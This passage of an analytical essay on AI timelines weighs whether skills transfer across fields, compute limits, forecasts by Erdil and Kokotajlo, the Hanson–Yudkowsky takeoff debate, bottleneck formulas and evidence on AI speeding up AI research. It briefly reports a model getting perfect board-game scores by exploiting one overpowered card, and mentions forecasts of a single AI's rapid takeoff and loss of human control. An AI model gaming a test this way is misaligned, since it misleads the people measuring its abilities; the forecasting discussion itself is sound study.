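Progress needs money on any of these views, but if one general ability drives it, the money goes mainly into computation and researchers. The total computation available for AI is growing about threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours, but that growth may slow sharply after 2028. ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, might then be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by 56% a year. A ninefold increase, which takes two years at the current rate, would then take almost five.

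Growth already shows signs of slowing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Field-by-field training adds another cost, with diminishing returns. Once developers have covered the most valuable occupations, each new one brings in less revenue for a similar outlay. 80,000 Hours describes a possible scenario in which AI automates the tasks with checkable answers, revenue stops growing, free models catch up and erode profits, and companies can no longer justify larger budgets. The remaining occupations would then have to wait, even if training for them were technically possible.

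If skills transfer strongly between fields, improvements pay for themselves more easily, because a better model is worth more to customers in every field. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support this. 80,000 Hours puts annualised revenue from the leading models at around $100 billion, with growth of 3 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 5.5 times in 2026 up to September. At the latest rate, it would reach $10 trillion in less than three years. But we can't tell from total revenue how much skill transfers, because the growth could come from many professions or mostly from programmers.

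If a model needs data on how customers behave over several years, a company can't shorten the wait by spending more. The company would also have to deploy its models before they worked well, to collect the data needed to improve them. 80,000 Hours lists this wait for data among the reasons AI progress could be slower than it expects.

A sharp fall in investment would help show how strongly skills transfer between fields. If transfer is strong, progress would slow by a similar amount in every field. If it is weak, models would keep the skills they had but almost completely stop improving at occupations that developers had not yet reached.

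### Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts

The forecasts of Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, differ by about a decade. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the discussion Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and Patel adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Kokotajlo forecasts a loss of human control if the companies do not slow down substantially.

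Erdil traces the difference mainly to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI speeds up further progress without more hardware. A short calculation shows how much depends on the chance of this happening before 2029, which Erdil puts at up to 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Suppose that such an explosion would bring full automation well before 2040. If Erdil's probability is 20% and *q* is the chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion, a median of 2040 requires

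$$0.2 + 0.8q = 0.5$$

so *q* is 37.5%. If Erdil kept that value but raised the probability of an early explosion to just over 50%, the median would fall to about 2029. Nearly the whole difference between the two dates could therefore come from one disagreement.

Domain-specific data is part of that disagreement. Erdil defines the explosion as happening with fixed computation and, apart from synthetic data, roughly fixed data. Under those conditions, AI could become expert in nursing or sales only if it needed little new information from nurses or salespeople. Kokotajlo expects this, and thinks current systems' inefficient use of data will "melt away" once progress accelerates. Someone who thought AI needed years of records from every profession would have to reject this part of the forecast, even if AI research were automated next year.

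But Erdil is only partly sceptical about general ability. He co-wrote the Mechanize essay predicting that varied training would produce adaptable models. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any of the many thousands of video games sold on the online shop Steam, and use a robot to fold laundry at about human speed. He mainly doubts that better software alone can sustain rapid progress. Neither he nor Kokotajlo has said how much of the probability depends on transfer and how much on the returns to AI research, so nobody can tell exactly how much of their disagreement concerns data.

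Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he has since moved towards Kokotajlo's view. His inference from progress in mathematics holds only if AI's abilities transfer twice, first from mathematics and code to AI research, and then from AI research to every other profession. The second transfer could happen indirectly if automated researchers invented a more efficient way for AI to learn.

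80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for slower progress that still produces it before 2036, and 30% for other outcomes, including decades of more ordinary progress. It warns that each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points. Its fast scenario requires some optimism about data bottlenecks. In its slowest scenario, models become excellent at clearly defined tasks but never learn to handle long, ill-defined ones. This is close to what people expect if they doubt that skills transfer between domains.

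### Leading indicators

In January 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow path and a fast path toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI improves mainly at self-contained problems with clear answers, and by 2035 it has changed daily life at least as much as the smartphone without overturning the economy. On the fast path, developers can generate most of the training data they need, so computation substitutes for both data and researchers. Even on this path, he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of lucky breakthroughs.

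Newman expected that if AI was on a fast path, there would be major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The table compares six of them with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Sign of a fast path | Late 2026 | Value as evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained progress in reasoning | ECI up 14 points a year; GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath | Low, because developers train heavily on mathematics |
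| Success at tasks without clear answers | 65% on Epoch AI's own work, below the standard for an employee | High |
| Agents that can work for many hours | Over 16 hours at 50% reliability, about three at 80%, mostly on software | Low until someone measures other fields |
| Larger models that improve broadly | Anthropic's Mythos well ahead of trend, probably because of more pretraining | Moderate |
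| Growing investment in data centres | Quarterly additions of computing capacity up 2.5-fold a year | Very low |
| A breakthrough in continual learning | Some learning from notes, but no established way to keep updating a model at work | High |

AI is on or ahead of Newman's fast path in the rows that provide the least evidence about transfer. For example, in August 2025 the 80,000 Hours reviewer predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models saturated the benchmark in September 2026. Bringing every forecast forward by the same four years would be a mistake, because it would assume that AI will beat forecasts in nursing or management by as much as it did in mathematics.

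AI shows some signs of progress on tasks where answers are harder to check. 80,000 Hours says that o1 improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI did not seem to have trained it on law. It also cites a New York Times test from March 2026, in which most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin. The first example depends on a guess about secret training data. The second may reflect years of feedback from human readers as much as general reasoning.

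A more useful indicator would be a time horizon for nursing or management, published with what developers had spent on training for that occupation. If the horizon doubled every four to six months with almost no direct training, forecasters could extend the software trend with much more confidence. If doubling took 20 months, they would need a separate forecast for each occupation, based on who was collecting its data and how long that would take.

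## What each answer implies for takeoff speed

In late 2008, more than a decade before GPT-3, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a machine's ability would come mostly from accumulated content or from a few general insights.

### Content or insight

Hanson states his premise most clearly in *I Heart CYC*, a post about a project whose staff had spent more than 20 years entering everyday knowledge into a database by hand. He agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that researchers overrate clever designs and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, even a project with a better design needs an enormous amount of content, and other people produce nearly all of it. When a project makes 1% of the tools and knowledge its system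 relies on and outsiders make the rest, doubling its own output increases the total by only 1%. The project can't race ahead of everyone else, and it does better by trading. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson therefore expected projects that exchanged content to beat those that worked alone.

This implies a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky expected, with many companies and countries advancing together. Hanson thought growth could still be fast in absolute terms. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, he suggested that intelligent machines might double the world economy in a month or less. But he expected the gains to spread, as the gains from farming and industry had.

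Yudkowsky thought that a single AI would probably, at some point, become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. One of his main examples was human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design and are separated by only a few million years of evolution, yet humans have been to the Moon. A modest improvement to a general learner can therefore make it better in many fields that nobody prepared it for. In *Hard Takeoff*, he added that an AI could use each improvement to its own design to find the next one. He thought this feedback would probably either die out or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. An insight can also stay inside one team, which makes the takeoff local, and Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

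Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo without training on any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since the program had not needed the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that success in a single game showed little about general ability.

Language models have given each of them some support. Nearly all the models share one fairly simple design and learn their knowledge instead of having programmers write it in, but they need trillions of words of other people's content. Leading companies have also stayed close together, as Hanson would expect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows OpenAI's best model only two points ahead of Anthropic's on the ECI in September 2026, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. But public models are an imperfect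 guide to a company's lead, because companies use stronger ones internally before releasing them.

### Could narrow skill be enough?

Patel argues for a fast takeoff without assuming that today's models are general. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 requires AI to become excellent at one field, AI research, which then improves its ability in all the others.

The argument starts from mathematics, where models went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. AI research also has measures that a computer can calculate, such as pretraining loss, and Patel thinks it may suit current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so they often value finding a new concept more than settling one more conjecture, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works.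 Toby Ord's observation that AI does not yet ask powerful mathematical questions would then matter less for AI research, because a model could make a great deal of progress on questions people have already asked.

Much of that progress might come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented two years earlier. Before 2017, researchers had already identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a way to train more in parallel and to pass information across long sequences. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas might find the next such design without a new theory.

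In the last step, better learning algorithms raise ability in every field. In his replies to objections, Patel describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that still does almost everything better than GPT-3. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates the two models. The takeoff could therefore begin with domain-specific skill in AI research, for which AI companies have unusually good data because they own the code and results of their experiments.

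Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is creating measures a model can't cheat on, along with the data to go with them. Patel replies that there are many measures of general ability besides loss. Researchers could test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

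These measures are less straightforward than they sound. On Epoch AI's board-game test, which is close to the first, GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores by relying on one overpowered card, so the scores did not show how well it had learned the rest of the game. The relativity test may instead be too hard. If every model fails it, a researcher can't use it to tell which of two algorithms is better.

Patel's reply about data is that researchers without expertise in other fields produced most past improvements. This fits Patel and Han's results, but those cover only pretraining. For later stages of training, companies still pay lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks. Automated researchers could write better pretraining filters by themselves, but for the later stages they would need either those professionals or an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Wu's objection is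 therefore strongest if such an algorithm is hard to find.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, told Patel that the main uncertainty is how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If a much better learner needs a very different design, millions of copies of an AI researcher making small improvements to the current design may not find it. That possibility challenges the common assumption that once an AI is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, a company can overcome any other obstacle by running millions of copies.

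### When part of the work cannot be hurried

Some data takes a fixed time to arrive, however clever the researchers are. If waiting for such data takes up a share *b* of the time needed for progress, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*). This is the same formula used for the engineer who spends half the day coding.

If a quarter of the time AI progress takes is spent waiting for real-world data, which can't be sped up, and the rest of the work goes ten times faster, overall progress is 1/(0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1, times faster. Ten years of progress would take 2.5 years of waiting for data and nine months for everything else. Even if everything else took no time, progress would be only four times faster.

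| Share that cannot be hurried | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | None |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When *b* is 25%, making the automated researchers another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.1 to 3.9. Reducing *b* to 5% without changing their speed raises it from 3.1 to 6.9. The need for real-world data can therefore matter more than how fast automated researchers become.

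People who think general reasoning drives progress expect *b* to be small, because a strong reasoner could work from existing knowledge and a few new facts. People who think each field needs its own data expect *b* to be large in most professions. It can also differ greatly between fields, because an AI working on mathematics or software rarely has to wait for real-world results, while one learning to treat chronic illness may wait years to see whether its advice helped. AI could then take off within months in software and over decades in medicine.

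The calculation assumes that the amount of data needed stays the same, which Patel and Kokotajlo doubt. If a better algorithm needed half as much real-world data and this halved the waiting time, the total speed-up in the example would rise from 3.1 to 5. If the waiting time fell to a tenth, the speed-up would be 10.

A company can also gather some kinds of data in parallel. A million copies of a sales agent would together collect 2,000 hours of experience, about a year's work for one person, in roughly seven seconds. But they would still need five years to learn how customers behave over a five-year contract. The relevant *b* includes only delays that parallel collection can't shorten, so counting all the data a profession produces would overstate *b*.

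*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. Christiano's main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of AI research. Like Kokotajlo's forecast, a one-year timeline leaves no time to collect years of new records from each profession.

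### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

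The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

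Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. One candidate is large-scale RL, which Anthropic may have adopted around then.

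Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public scores are still informative, but they come from tasks with clear answers, where transfer is hardest to distinguish from targeted training.

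The result surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic had said in a public report in August that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

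If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the rate of progress, its help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, *b* could then be at most about 56% for AI research. That would rule out the view that much more than half of AI research depends on things AI can't speed up. METR did not measure nursing or sales, so this limit can't be assumed to hold there.

Anthropic has also published how much of its research AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a scale like the one for self-driving cars, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but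 did none of the work fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated the 26%. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and messages, sorted them into several hundred categories, and had Claude investigate how its staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each one was. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, and the share of tasks it leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go 1.8 times as fast, the company would also have to do the other 74% about a third faster. This is plausible, because AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

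OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Patel notes that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The company also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long agents run, not how many discoveries they make. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

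OpenAI likewise warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as these measures. Its November update shows that the agents' performance is uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If skill in one part of AI research doesn't fully carry over to another, Patel's comparison with mathematics is weaker.

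### Choosing which experiments to run

Even when AI writes all the code, a researcher still has to decide which experiments to run with limited compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this ability separately from programming. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and aligning a model against hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 chip, using at most 40 hours of chip time. They also had 24 human experts work through the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

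Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is a compute efficiency gain with the expert as the old method and the model as the new one.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

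The quality of the final result, however, did not accelerate. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout, measured by how far a model's best solution exceeded a simple starting point, compared with the expert's. The two findings are compatible because a model can reach the expert's result very early and then improve on it slowly. At the recent rates, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year and the quality of the final result only 1.8-fold. The compute multiplier is more relevant to a company that wants familiar kinds of improvement sooner, and the quality of the final result to one that wants to go beyond what experts can do, which a fast takeoff eventually requires.

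The tasks also gave models a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. These drops still support Wu's objection, although neither was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the score available.

Models rarely produced new ideas. Among 540 of their final submissions, most of the better ones combined published methods or modified one, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained no new components either. This fits Patel's account of progress through known ideas, but it does not resolve O'Neill's worry about a very different design.

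Models are weaker at judging what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, a separate test with a similar name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

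TasteVal may also contain some evidence of transfer. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of general progress. That would be a good example of an ability growing without training data specific to it. But companies have good reason to train models on the records of their own research.

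When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into a model from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the probability that better experimental choices alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the trend continues and that results on one chip carry over to research on many thousands of chips.

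### Algorithms whose benefit appears only at scale

A software intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. A common model gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *A* as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,I^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

where *I* is the research effort, *k* is a constant, λ determines how much extra effort helps, and β determines how fast the remaining improvements get harder. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency also doubles the effort, because the same chips can do twice as much thinking. Growth then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

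If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 5.8 times as long as the first doubling. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.67, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 times as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes two months, the thousandfold improvement takes about a year in the first case and more than three years in the second.

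Trammell, whose report Epoch AI summarises, argues that such models leave out how well millions of virtual researchers could divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Poor coordination would make extra effort less useful, which would lower *r*.

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason this estimate might be too high. Some algorithms, like the transformer, save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. A hypothetical new design might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. In the past, companies discovered such algorithms and then made their training runs much larger, which increased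 the benefit. With fixed hardware, they would get only the smaller gain.

How much this matters depends on how companies measure progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With its 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports an efficiency gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it would also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain from algorithms alone would be 2.5.

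Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. The growth rate depends on the logarithm of the gain, and in this example it falls by about a quarter. An *r* of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, still enough for an explosion, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. The correction could therefore determine whether an explosion occurs if *r* is only slightly above 1.

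A similar correction applies to data. A company that measures efficiency by test performance counts better training data as part of the gain. Suppose half of the growth in efficiency came from examples that human professionals wrote, and AI could neither replace nor speed up that work. That half would not accelerate with the rest, and the *r* that automated research could sustain would fall from an estimated 1.5 to 0.75. If the gain from data came instead from filters and synthetic text, automated researchers could keep producing it, and no correction would be needed.

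Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to correct for scale. The companies could measure the effect of human data in the same way, by training another model with the new algorithms, the old amount of computation and only the expert-written examples they had a year earlier.
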